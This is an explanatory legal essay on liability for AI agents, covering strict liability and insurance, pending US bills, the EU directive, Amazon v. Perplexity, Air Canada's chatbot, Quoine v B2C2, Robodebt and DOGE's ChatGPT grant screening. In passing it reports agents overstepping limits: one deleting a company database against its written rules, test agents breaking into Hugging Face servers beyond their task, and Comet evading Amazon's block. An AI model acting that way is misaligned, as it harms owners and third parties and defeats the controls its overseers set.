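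In their 2024 essay *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions*, Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that AI agents lack intentions, so the law should judge their conduct by objective standards, such as what a reasonable person would have done, rather than by mental state. Li notes in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* that responsibility falls on the humans or companies acting as principals. Ayres and Balkin also argue that a company should not get a lighter duty of care by replacing a human with software. This seems right, because otherwise a newspaper could reduce its exposure to defamation claims by replacing its reporters with software.

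The Rhode Island bill would instead presume that an AI system had a particular state of mind if a jury would infer that state of mind from similar human conduct. The defendant could rebut the presumption. LawAI, a legal research institute, warns that treating AI actions like human actions may lead courts to overlook important differences between the two. The comparison is easy for a break-in, but it will be harder when an exploratory system does something that no human has tried.

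Yao would borrow another rule from employment law. If a delivery driver stops for coffee on the way to a customer, courts call this a "detour" and the employer is still liable for an accident. If the driver abandons the deliveries to visit a friend in another city, courts call it a "frolic" and the employer is not liable. Yao compares this with "autonomous drift", in which an agent changes its intermediate goals or takes unapproved steps without checking with the user. A court could read the interaction log to find where the agent departed from its assigned task.

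Under this approach, the PocketOS deletion looks more like a detour. The agent was trying to fix a problem that had interrupted its work, so the loss would stay with PocketOS. The rule works less well for a frolic. The victim of a human employee's frolic can still sue the employee, but if an AI agent's deployer is excused, the victim gets nothing unless someone else has to pay. This is presumably why Yao combines the rule with strict product liability. Yao also proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard for developers that would require agents to check their constraints and keep proper logs. Such a check before the deletion might have saved PocketOS's database.

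### A test that should not go ahead

The difference between negligence and strict liability matters most when reasonable care does not remove the danger. Suppose a test programme is worth $1.5 million to a laboratory but, even with reasonable care, has a 2% chance of causing outsiders a $100 million loss. The expected loss is $2 million, so on average the programme does $500,000 more harm than good.

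| Rule | Laboratory's expected cost | Expected profit | Does it run the test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | $0 | $1.5 million | Yes |
| Strict liability, laboratory can pay $100 million | $2 million | −$0.5 million | No |
| Strict liability, laboratory can pay only $50 million | $1 million | $0.5 million | Yes |
| Strict liability with compulsory insurance for $100 million | $2 million or more | −$0.5 million or less | No |

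Under negligence, the laboratory owes nothing if the accident happens, because it took reasonable care. A court could in principle decide that running the test at all was unreasonable, but Weil doubts that courts would look at the question so broadly. Strict liability makes the laboratory take the whole $2 million into account.

Strict liability also gives the laboratory a reason to look for better precautions. If a new monitoring method costs $300,000 and halves the chance of an accident, the expected loss falls to $1 million and the test becomes worth running, with an expected profit of $200,000. Under negligence, the laboratory has little reason to develop the method if it is not yet standard practice.

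Strict liability deters less once the damages exceed what the laboratory can pay. A laboratory with $50 million would go bankrupt after the accident and pay only half the damages. With a 2% chance of an accident, it expects to pay $1 million, so it runs the test. In this example, any laboratory that can pay less than $75 million would do the same.

### Insurance and punitive damages

Compulsory insurance can fix this if the insurer covers the full $100 million. However little money the laboratory has, the insurer would have to charge at least $2 million to break even, which is more than the test is worth. An insurer might also charge less if the laboratory adopted the new monitoring method. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) proposes requiring coverage that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities. A developer that could neither buy a policy nor persuade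 investors to put up the money could not deploy the model.

Li, an actuary, says the risks of AI agents are hard to price because the agents leave thin audit trails and behave unpredictably. In the example, an insurer that put the chance of an accident at 1% instead of 2% might charge about $1 million, and the harmful test would go ahead. Insurers also cannot cover unlimited losses. Since 1957, US law has required nuclear operators to buy insurance but has limited their total liability, so the public carries the risk of the largest accidents. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) draws lessons for AI from this precedent. Weil rejects it as a model because regulators know how to make reactors safe, but nobody knows how to do this for arbitrarily capable AI systems.

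For losses too large to insure, Weil would use punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation. These would charge companies for near misses, since a company cannot pay for a catastrophe after it happens. Weil imagines an AI system that tricks 100 people into joining a risky drug trial, and each suffers $100,000 of harm. A jury finds that deploying the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected loss from that risk is $2 billion, so each of the 100 participants would receive $20 million in punitive damages as well as $100,000 in compensation.

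The same method could work on the laboratory with $50 million, whose expected payments are $1 million too low. If the test also had a 10% chance of causing a small accident that revealed the larger danger, a court could add $10 million in punitive damages after each such accident. The laboratory would then expect to pay another $1 million and would cancel the test. If small accidents were rarer, the awards would have to be larger. Weil acknowledges that the method fails if such accidents are unlikely.

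Weil's proposal would also need changes in the law. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness. The Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation will satisfy the Constitution, and the award in Weil's example is 200 times the compensation. Some precedent does support Weil. In *TXO Production v. Alliance Resources* (1993), the Court upheld a $10 million punitive award on top of $19,000 in compensation, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more damage.

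### The rules in force and proposed

Five measures would affect who pays, some much more than others. The law firm Baker McKenzie describes the California law, and the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act* summarises the bill of that name section by section.

| Measure | Who is liable | Standard | Who may sue |
|---|---|---|---|
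| California AB 316, in force since January 2026 | Whoever developed, modified or used the AI system | Existing grounds, such as negligence, without the defence that the AI acted autonomously | Anyone who already has a claim |
| EU Product Liability Directive, due in national law by 9 December 2026 | Manufacturers, including software developers; sometimes importers and others | Strict liability for defective products | Private individuals |
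| AI LEAD Act (Senators Durbin and Hawley) | Developers; deployers that substantially modify or intentionally misuse a system | Product liability, including defective design and failure to warn | The US Attorney General, state attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals |
| AI Agent Accountability Act (Senators Hawley and Murphy) | Developers | Failure to put reasonable limits on a model's hacking abilities | Not specified in Stanciuc's report |
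| CLAIM Act draft (Representative Trahan) | Developers | Liability even if the developer took reasonable care | Not specified in Stanciuc's report |

Under AB 316, OpenAI could not defend itself in a California court by saying that its agents acted on their own, but the law preserves arguments about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. A developer might still argue that it could not have foreseen what its agent would do, which is close to the argument that the law forbids.

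The EU directive goes further for the people it covers. It treats software as a product, and a court can presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Companies cannot use a contract to exclude their liability. Yet neither Hugging Face nor PocketOS could use the directive, because only private individuals can claim and it does not cover data used for professional purposes. It also applies only to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, which leaves out purely internal tests. Manufacturers can normally escape liability if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. This defence could help the maker of an exploratory system, although member states may remove it in some circumstances.

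The AI LEAD Act would do the most to restrict contractual caps on liability. It would make terms unenforceable if they unreasonably limit liability for harm caused by an AI system, including terms between a developer and a deployer. If the developer were insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the deployer might have to pay in its place. The bill covers harm to businesses as well as consumers, but it lists only individuals and public officials as plaintiffs, so it is unclear whether PocketOS itself could sue.

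The Hawley–Murphy bill appears to keep a form of negligence, since its test is whether the developer's limits were reasonable. It fits the Hugging Face case well but would probably do little for a customer whose agent deletes a database. Trahan's draft is closest to what Weil wants, and in the worked example it is the only one of the three American proposals that would clearly make a careful laboratory pay. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its current term ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

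### Whether existing law is enough

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, argue that existing liability law works better than new rules. Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". One advantage of existing law is that judges can adapt negligence to new facts without first agreeing on how dangerous AI is. Calo told Axios that negligence law can also push companies towards better testing, as it has in computer security. Ryan Clarkson, a lawyer whose firm has sued several AI companies, thinks consumer protection and product liability law can address much of the problem.

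Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, also wants to use his agency's existing powers. Brinsa reports that Ferguson objects to treating AI tools as independent actors, and said that when companies claimed to have lost control of a system, the records later showed that it had followed its instructions. Ordinary negligence law would cover most cases if that were generally true, but PocketOS's agent broke its written rules, and many of OpenAI's agents had identified their actions as outside the scope of their task. Bessent's principle is an argument for changing the law, because creators are currently liable for what they build only if someone can prove carelessness or a defect.

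The other objection is that strict liability would deter useful work. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung raised this concern in an article. Weil replied that a developer that has to pay for the harm it causes will give up only projects whose risks exceed their benefits.

This holds only if the developer also receives the benefits. Suppose the laboratory's test would teach other companies how to prevent attacks, knowledge worth $1 million to them. The test is then worth $2.5 million in total, against an expected loss of $2 million, so it should go ahead. Under strict liability the laboratory would still cancel it, because its own share of the benefit is only $1.5 million. The example is realistic, since developers run tests like OpenAI's partly to learn how dangerous their models are. Weil would solve the problem with grants, tax credits or prizes, and here a grant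 of a little over $500,000 would be enough. But the grant has to exist before the laboratory decides, and a legislature could easily pass the liability rule without funding it.

Keeping the present rules doesn't remove the cost of accidents either. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, an essay that compares today's advocates of AI liability with earlier tort reformers, concedes that the advocates have a point. It asks whether users, including small businesses with little technical expertise, should bear all these risks. PocketOS, a software company, had written safety rules for its agent and still lost its database. A car rental firm that used such an agent directly would probably be less prepared.

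## Amazon v. Perplexity: whose permission does an AI agent need?

The AI company Perplexity makes a web browser called Comet. Its built-in AI agent, the Assistant, can shop in a user's Amazon account. Users have agreed to this, but Amazon has forbidden it. In August 2026 a federal appeals court held that Perplexity was probably not breaking the hacking laws, because the user is the one who enters Amazon's computers. The court did not decide whose permission counts when an AI company enters a website's computers itself. An earlier case suggests that the company would need the website's permission as well as the user's.

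Unlike the break-in at Hugging Face, this dispute concerns an agent doing what its developer built it to do. The Assistant acted within its actual authority whenever it bought what a user had asked for. The issue was whether it also needed permission from a third party, Amazon.

### From the first warning to the amended complaint

Amazon reportedly asked Perplexity to stop using shopping agents in its store in late 2024. Perplexity agreed but started again when it released Comet, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Amazon's terms require AI agents to identify themselves and to stay on the public parts of its site, and Comet did neither. Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025, and alleges in its complaint that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that evaded it (PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*). Amazon contacted Perplexity's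 chief executive twice in September, sent a formal demand to stop on 31 October and sued on 4 November.

Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. Perplexity accuses Amazon of using its market power to stifle competition. Amazon also has money at stake, because people don't see advertisements when software shops for them.

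On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in San Francisco granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while the case continues. According to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law*, it barred Perplexity from using AI agents in the password-protected parts of Amazon's site and required it to delete customer data the agents had collected there. Chesney delayed the order for a week so Perplexity could appeal. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, suspended the order before it took effect.

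A three-judge appeal panel cancelled the injunction on 4 August. Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, but on 10 September the court left the panel's ruling in place (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026)). The case returned to the district court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. There appears to have been no further ruling by early December 2026.

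### What "access" and "without authorization" mean

Amazon relied on section 1030(a)(2) of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the basic hacking offence at issue in the Hugging Face break-in. A victim who sues under it must have lost at least $5,000 within a year. The case depended on two of the offence's terms, "access" and "authorisation".

Access means entering a computer system, and authorisation is permission to enter. The leading case on both is *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police officer had taken money to search a police database, and the Supreme Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to use the database and his reason for using it was irrelevant. The Court compared authorisation to a gate that is either up or down. In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit held that a company collecting data from public web pages was probably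 not accessing them without authorisation, since anyone can visit such pages.

*Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016) looked more promising for Amazon. Power ran a website that let people manage several social media accounts in one place, and with its users' consent it sent messages through their Facebook accounts. Facebook told Power to stop, but Power continued. The Ninth Circuit held that Power lacked authorisation from that point, even with its users' consent. The court compared this to someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe deposit box and takes a shotgun to the bank. If the bank bans him, his friend's permission doesn't give him the right to return.

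### How the two courts reasoned

Chesney's ruling follows *Power Ventures* closely. MediaPost's *Perplexity Presses Appeals Court To Scrap Amazon Ban* reports that she found "strong evidence" that Perplexity entered accounts with customers' permission but without Amazon's. Amazon had refused permission in its terms and then repeated the refusal directly to Perplexity.

The appeals court instead asked who had entered Amazon's computers, a point *Power Ventures* had more or less assumed. Its answer depended on how Comet works. The browser runs on the user's computer and loads Amazon's pages there. The Assistant takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. The browser carries out those instructions on Amazon's site, and Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's.

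Amazon argued that this made little difference, because Perplexity's servers were deciding how to navigate the store. Perplexity compared the Assistant to a browser feature that fills in a saved address. The judges sided with Perplexity and held that the Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" and that the user is the one using it. The digital rights group EFF had made a similar argument in a brief that the court praised for its clear account of the system.

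| | District court, March 2026 | Ninth Circuit, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who accessed Amazon's computers? | Perplexity, through Comet | The user, with the Assistant's help |
| Whose permission counts? | Amazon's, even if the user consents | Not decided |
| Main earlier case | *Power Ventures*, on permission | *Van Buren*, on the meaning of access |
| Would Amazon suffer irreparable harm? | Yes | Amazon's evidence was weak |
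| Result | Injunction granted | Injunction cancelled |

The court distinguished *Power Ventures* because Power's own systems had sent messages on Facebook's platform. It found *Meta Platforms v. BrandTotal* (2022) more helpful. In that case, a district court had refused to impose liability for a browser extension that collected data Facebook had already sent to the user's computer. The law firm Ropes & Gray explains that the Assistant did more than that extension, but that neither developer's servers communicated directly with the website.

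The judges were also reluctant to extend a criminal statute. The Act's words mean the same thing in civil and criminal cases, so the rule that serious doubts about their meaning favour the defendant applied even though this case was civil. If Perplexity's conduct were hacking, customers who used the Assistant might be guilty of aiding it.

In terms of the bank example, the appeals court thought that the customer had gone into the bank herself while Perplexity gave her directions over the phone. The court was right about which computer contacted Amazon, but it understated Perplexity's role, because a customer can type one sentence and leave the room while Perplexity's servers choose each step.

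The ruling also makes liability depend heavily on where the browser runs. If the same browser ran in Perplexity's data centre, it could buy the same toothpaste from the same account, but Perplexity might then be accessing Amazon itself. The law firm Wilson Sonsini therefore advises developers to avoid direct connections between their own computers and the websites their agents visit. This distinction seems to make more sense under a statute against break-ins, where a court has to identify who went in, than it would under a rule meant to respect Amazon's wishes.

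### Three agents, one ruling

Suppose a customer asks the Assistant to buy the cheapest printer on Amazon, and it does. The Ninth Circuit provisionally decided that in such a case the customer, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon. Because the appeal concerned a preliminary injunction, the court decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on the evidence so far. It did not consider whether Amazon had authorised the access or had lost $5,000 (ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026)).

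Suppose a customer asks only for a comparison of printer prices, and the Assistant goes to the checkout and buys a printer. The court did not decide a case like this. Perplexity could still argue that its servers never contacted Amazon's. But it had also argued that any intent to enter protected areas, such as the checkout page, belonged to the user, because the Assistant acted at the user's direction. That argument fails here because the customer didn't request the purchase. Since she also didn't intend to enter the checkout, a court might conclude that nobody intentionally accessed that part of the site.

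The court also did not decide what happens when no user directs the agent. If Perplexity ran agents from its own servers to collect prices from inside customers' accounts, it would look much more like Power, and Amazon's refusal would probably decide the case. OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face are a harder example. They did not go through a customer's browser to reach the servers they entered, so the access would be easier to attribute to OpenAI, but the Act would still require someone to have intended it.

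The court left open the possibility that a developer could be liable for an agent that acts more autonomously or communicates more directly with a website (Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*). Greater autonomy makes it less plausible that the user is the one accessing the site, but it also makes it harder to prove that the developer intended any particular visit. The Act could therefore become less useful against agents as they become more autonomous.

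### What a website can still do

The appeals court said in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. Those terms bind customers who have agreed to them, so Amazon could close the account of a customer who uses Comet or sue the customer for breach of contract. But suing customers would be bad for business, and the damages would be small.

To use its contract terms against Perplexity, Amazon would have to show that Perplexity had accepted them or had wrongfully induced customers to break them. The second is a tort usually called interference with contract. LinkedIn's case against hiQ is encouraging for Amazon. After losing its appeal under the hacking law, LinkedIn persuaded the district court that hiQ had breached its user agreement, and the case ended with a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction.

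Another possible tort is trespass to chattels, which means interfering with someone's movable property, including servers. California's Supreme Court limited this claim in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), holding that unwanted e-mails were not a trespass unless they damaged Intel's computers or impaired how they worked. A few shopping agents that load pages about as fast as people do would probably not meet that test, but a large number that slowed the site down might.

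In *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), law professor Eric Goldman points to a 2007 case that Ticketmaster won against RMG. As Goldman understands the facts, RMG supplied ticket brokers with software for buying scarce tickets and helped them avoid being blocked. If so, a company can be liable for supplying a tool that its customers operate. Goldman also warns that relying on terms of service could expose people to serious legal claims if they don't check each site's rules before visiting it.

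Amazon can also block agents without going to court. On 20 September 2026 it began blocking Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, and showed users a message saying that an unauthorised agent was breaching its terms. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta had refused a request to remove Amazon from Muse. A block takes effect immediately and requires no proof of harm, but it works only while the site can tell an agent from a human. Perplexity had declined to make Comet identify itself, and Amazon's 2025 barrier reportedly lasted less than a day.

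A failed block can still help in court, because it shows that the site had refused access and that the developer knew. In *Who's Really at the Keyboard?*, Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues (2026) advise retailers to record their blocks, any attempts to get around them and the resulting harm.

### A legal right to send an agent

The AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced in the US Senate on 21 July 2026, would take much of this decision away from Amazon. Its "right of delegation" would let users appoint an AI agent to act for them on certain large online platforms. These platforms would have to admit the agents on the same terms as users and could not favour their own agents.

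Agent providers would also have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), keep auditable records, follow users' instructions and avoid self-dealing. According to a summary of the *AI AGENT Act* from Senator Mark Warner's office, agents would have to make clear to websites that they have valid authorisation. A platform could impose security conditions and revoke a malicious agent's access, but it would have to report refusals to the FTC, which could review them.

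If the bill covered Amazon's store, a registered shopping agent could enter even if Amazon objected. But it is unclear whether Comet, as it worked in 2025, would benefit. Under the bill, agents would use a separate entrance that platforms build for them, and according to Davis Wright Tremaine, the bill does not address agents that control a user's browser and appear to be the user. Perplexity won its appeal on that design, but might gain a right to shop on Amazon if it switched to the separate entrance.

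The FTC's power to cancel a registration could be a stronger control than a private lawsuit, because it would immediately end an agent's right to use every covered platform. But the bill barely addresses agents that exceed their authority. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive booking than expected. The bill would require the agent to follow the user's instructions, but it doesn't specify whether the user, the hotel, the platform or the agent's provider bears the loss. The bill was still before the Senate Commerce Committee when the firm wrote, and it faces the same January deadline as the liability bills.

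### Injunctions as a way to stop an AI agent

Injunctions can be slow. Amazon's took 125 days to obtain and never came into force. The appeals court cancelled it nine months after Amazon sued. Courts can issue a temporary restraining order within days, sometimes without hearing the other side, but even that might have been too slow to help Hugging Face, whose servers OpenAI's agents entered over about three days.

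The proof requirements are also demanding. Amazon had to show that it would probably win, that it would otherwise suffer harm that money could not repair, that the balance of hardship favoured it and that an injunction would serve the public interest. Chesney found all four, but the Ninth Circuit rejected her conclusions. The judges thought Amazon had only weak evidence that the Assistant might not choose the best product or price, and that an injunction "would impair consumer choice". A company would find it much easier to prove irreparable harm if an agent were deleting its database.

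Evidence about what an agent did may also be hard to collect. ComplexDiscovery's *Ninth Circuit vacates Amazon injunction; AI agent logs emerge as eDiscovery issue* notes that the records can be split among the user's device, the user's account and the AI company's systems. These records matter for Amazon's next attempt because its amended complaint accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something false about its own servers. If Amazon could show that those servers communicated directly with Amazon's, the appeal ruling would lose its factual basis.

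An injunction binds the defendant, its staff and others who knowingly act together with it. An order against Perplexity would not have stopped Meta from launching Muse, and Amazon would have had to sue Meta separately. Such an order would do even less about agents that people run on their own computers using freely available software, because there may be no company to sue. A court order cannot bind the software itself, so a judge can only order people to change it or switch it off.

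However, if an injunction takes effect, intent matters much less. A company that breaks one can be held in civil contempt and made to pay fines or compensation. The Supreme Court held in *McComb v. Jacksonville Paper* (1949) that this applies even if the company did not break the order wilfully. If Perplexity were under an order to keep its agents off Amazon, it could not excuse a visit just by saying that no employee had intended it, but it could still defend itself by showing that it had taken all reasonable steps to comply.

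An injunction would be a useful way to control an exploratory system, except that it must describe what it forbids in reasonable detail. Amazon could meet that requirement by asking for an order that named its own store. But a judge would be reluctant to order OpenAI never to let its agents break into anyone's computers, because courts generally avoid orders that just tell a defendant to obey the law. A judge could more easily order specific precautions, such as monitoring every test, which would protect potential victims who can't be named in advance.

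## When a program acts without authority, does its act stand?

An injunction controls what a company's software does next, but doesn't settle whether a promise, trade or demand for money the software has already made still stands. A private company must often honour its program's acts, because the law protects people who reasonably relied on them. If a public body's program did something the body had no legal power to do, courts often undo it to protect the people affected.

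### Air Canada's chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario in November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver. According to the site's chatbot, passengers could claim the airline's reduced bereavement fare up to 90 days after the ticket was issued, even if they had already travelled. The answer linked to a page that said passengers could not claim the fare after travelling. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied for a refund within a week. Air Canada admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but refused to pay.

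Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but didn't explain why. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, tribunal member Rivers (2024) called this "a remarkable submission" because Air Canada was in effect treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Rivers held that the chatbot was just part of the website, and that the airline was responsible for all the information on it. Air Canada had to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

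Calling the chatbot an agent did not free Air Canada from responsibility. The same argument would have failed for a human, because an employer is normally responsible for what an employee at the ticket desk tells customers.

Moffatt won for negligent misrepresentation, which required proof that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care, that its statement was wrong or misleading, that it had been careless, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. Damages for negligent misrepresentation put the customer in the position they would have been in without the statement. Apparent authority would have held the airline to the chatbot's promise without proof of carelessness, just as a court held the Edison record company to its agent's promise of ordinary fees.

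Both grounds would probably have produced the same sum in this case, because Rivers treated the bereavement fare as the flights' market value. In other cases the sums can differ greatly. Suppose a chatbot wrongly promises a free upgrade worth C$2,000 to a customer who would have booked the flight anyway. A misrepresentation claim would be worth little, because the customer lost little or nothing by relying on the promise. Under apparent authority, the airline would owe the upgrade or its value if a reasonable customer would have believed the offer.

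An airline that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might also defeat a negligence claim. Rivers didn't have to consider this because Air Canada provided no information about the kind of chatbot it used. A lawyer's note on the case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Sookman, 2024), describes the decision as an incremental step beyond earlier law, which had focused on pre-programmed tools. Other courts need not follow the decision because it is a small-claims ruling.

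### Contracts that no human has read

Moffatt read the chatbot's answer before buying, but when two programs trade with each other, the people on both sides may not know that a contract exists. Electronic-transactions statutes partly address this problem. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which nearly every American state has adopted, provides that programs can form a contract even if no individual was aware of their actions or reviewed the terms. The federal E-SIGN Act adds that the program's action must be legally attributable to the person it is supposed to bind.

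These statutes stop a company from escaping a contract just because no human agreed to it. They provide much less guidance on what happens when a program agrees to something absurd. The uniform act lets an individual who makes a mistake while dealing with a company's program cancel in some circumstances. For example, a shopper who types 11 instead of 1 may be able to cancel if the program gave no chance to correct the error. The act gives no such right to a company whose own program made the mistake.

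The leading case on absurd bargains comes from Singapore, where Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and B2C2 traded on it using automated software. B2C2's program normally based its prices on other orders on the exchange. Its designer, Maxime Boonen, also set it to offer to sell one ether for 10 bitcoin when there were too few orders to use. In April 2017 that was about 250 times the market price.

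On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to make the matching changes to its own trading program, which supplied most of the orders on the exchange. Over the next few days, those orders ran out. On the night of 19 April, the exchange's software calculated from the remaining orders that two customers who had borrowed ether might be unable to repay it. The software bought ether for them at the best price available, which was B2C2's fallback price. B2C2 received about 3,093 bitcoin for ether worth about 12 bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, although its terms described a completed order as irreversible, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract.

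### What the programmer knew

A contract can be void for unilateral mistake if one side is wrong about a fundamental term and the other side knows it. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (Menon, 2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal rejected this defence by four votes to one. The majority held that the two customers were not mistaken about the terms, because the programs had set the price exactly as their makers had designed them to. The customers' mistake was to assume that the exchange would not break down.

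Menon added that B2C2 would have won even if this had been the right kind of mistake, because B2C2 had not known about it. No human took part in the trades, so the court had to decide whose knowledge counted, and it chose the programmer's. It asked whether Boonen knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would accept the fallback price, and whether he meant to take advantage of that. Anything he learned between writing the program and the trades would also have counted. The trial judge had found that Boonen chose the price mainly to keep the program running and to protect B2C2 in very unusual conditions, so the trades stood.

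This test makes sense for a program like B2C2's, which always produces the same output from the same input. Someone chose the price of 10 bitcoin, and a court can ask why. But suppose the program had learned from millions of past trades that absurd offers are profitable when other orders disappear. Nobody at B2C2 would have chosen the price or thought about who might accept it. B2C2 could then keep the profits from a strategy that might have made the trades void if a human had written it.

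The court's willingness to consider later knowledge would help a little. If Boonen had noticed the pattern in his records and left the program running, he would have had the knowledge the test requires. But a firm that never checked its records would be better off than one that did. Singapore's courts can also set a contract aside if the other party should have known of the mistake, but only if that party also acted unconscionably, which is hard to show when nobody was paying attention.

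### The dissent and a later proposal

The dissenting judge, Jonathan Mance, would have asked what any reasonable trader would have thought on learning what had happened. That was easy to answer here, because at 6.15 the next morning Boonen himself had e-mailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords", and that using them should not commit people to a bargain that anyone would recognise as the result of a serious malfunction. He would have let Quoine reverse the trades, since nobody had suggested that this would harm B2C2 or any third party.

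The majority thought it artificial to imagine humans reviewing the trades, because both sides had chosen to trade without any such review. Menon had a good point about certainty, since a trader who has already resold the bitcoin needs to know whether the first sale is final. An exchange can also reserve a right to cancel abnormal trades. Quoine had tried to do this in a risk statement on its website, but the court held that the statement was not part of the contract.

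Mance's test seems better for programs that learn because it doesn't require a human mind behind the price. But it would have to allow for honest bargains that merely look strange. An exploratory system might offer an unusually high price because it has detected something other traders have missed, and a court that asked only what a reasonable trader would think could mistake this for a malfunction.

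The 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting, which the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law drafted for countries to adopt, includes a provision closer to Mance's view. Under it, a party cannot rely on an automated action if the other party could not reasonably have expected it and the first party knew or should have known this. Quoine's customers could hardly have expected to pay 250 times the market price, but whether B2C2 should have known this at the time or only the next morning would still be arguable. The provision would do less for those who deploy exploratory systems, because someone who uses a system to get results nobody has thought of will find it hard to argue that a surprising result was unexpected.

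### Robodebt

The Australian government's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, raised debts against people who had supposedly been overpaid welfare. Its program followed fixed rules, with simple division as the crucial step, and did not use machine learning.

Australian law calculated most of these benefits from a person's income in each fortnight. The program took the person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year. Suppose a student earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost the job and correctly claimed benefits in the second half. The program would assume an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those with no income, and calculate an overpayment. The government asked people to correct such figures, sometimes with payslips that were years old. If they didn't, the government could base the debt on the averaged income.

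Deanna Amato challenged such a debt in the Federal Court after the government had taken her tax refund to cover it. On 27 November 2019, with the government's agreement, the court declared the demand invalid. The information before the decision-maker could not have shown that she owed the money, so there was no legal basis for the demand or for the 10% penalty added to it.

The government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. It promised refunds in 2020 and agreed to pay A$112 million in a class-action settlement approved in 2021. In September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation. A Royal Commission, the most powerful kind of public inquiry in Australia, reported in 2023 that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The Commission found that government lawyers had warned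 in 2014 that averaging income in this way did not comply with the law, and that the Cabinet had approved the scheme without knowing about this advice.

### Why a public body's act can be invalid

A public body may do only what the law gives it power to do, whereas a private company may do anything the law doesn't forbid. A public body's act outside its powers is called *ultra vires*, Latin for "beyond the powers", and a court can declare that it never had legal effect. Amato did not have to prove that anyone had been careless or had intended to break the law. Claims against the developers of AI agents are so difficult because they require that kind of proof.

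Australia's social security law already allowed a computer program to make decisions on an official's behalf, so automation itself was not the problem. That provision let the program use the department's powers but gave the department no new ones. An exploratory system could likewise find a better way to detect overpayments, but no method could create a debt that the statute did not recognise. This limit applies even to methods that nobody foresaw, so lawmakers don't have to list them in advance.

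This control can fail because an invalid demand looks just like a valid one until someone challenges it. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that reviewed welfare decisions, ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal, and tribunal rulings at that level were not public, so most people who received demands never heard of the ruling. Robodebt continued for more than two years after the decision.

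### The humanities grants

In April 2025 the US government cancelled more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), worth over $100 million. Two officials from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body, had selected the grants. One of them, Justin Fox, pasted short grant descriptions into ChatGPT and asked whether each related "at all to DEI", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion. He asked for answers under 120 characters and did not define DEI. ChatGPT answered yes for the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany and for a whaling museum's display of a whale skeleton.

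On 7 May 2026 a federal judge in New York, McMahon (2026), ruled in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* that the cancellations violated the rights to free speech and equal protection, and that DOGE officials had no statutory power to choose which grants to end. Because the officials lacked that power, the cancellations would have been *ultra vires* even if all of ChatGPT's answers had been sensible, or if Fox had read all the applications himself.

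ChatGPT's role mattered more to the constitutional claims. The government suggested that ChatGPT was responsible for any viewpoint discrimination, an argument that resembles Air Canada's. McMahon rejected it and called ChatGPT the government's "chosen instrument". DOGE had picked the tool, written the question and adopted the answers, and the government could not identify a single grant that Fox had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT's answer.

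This reasoning depends on humans having adopted the output. If an AI agent sent out cancellation notices by itself, the constitutional claims would be harder because no official would have endorsed its reasons, but the question of power might be easier because nobody Congress had authorised to decide would have decided anything.

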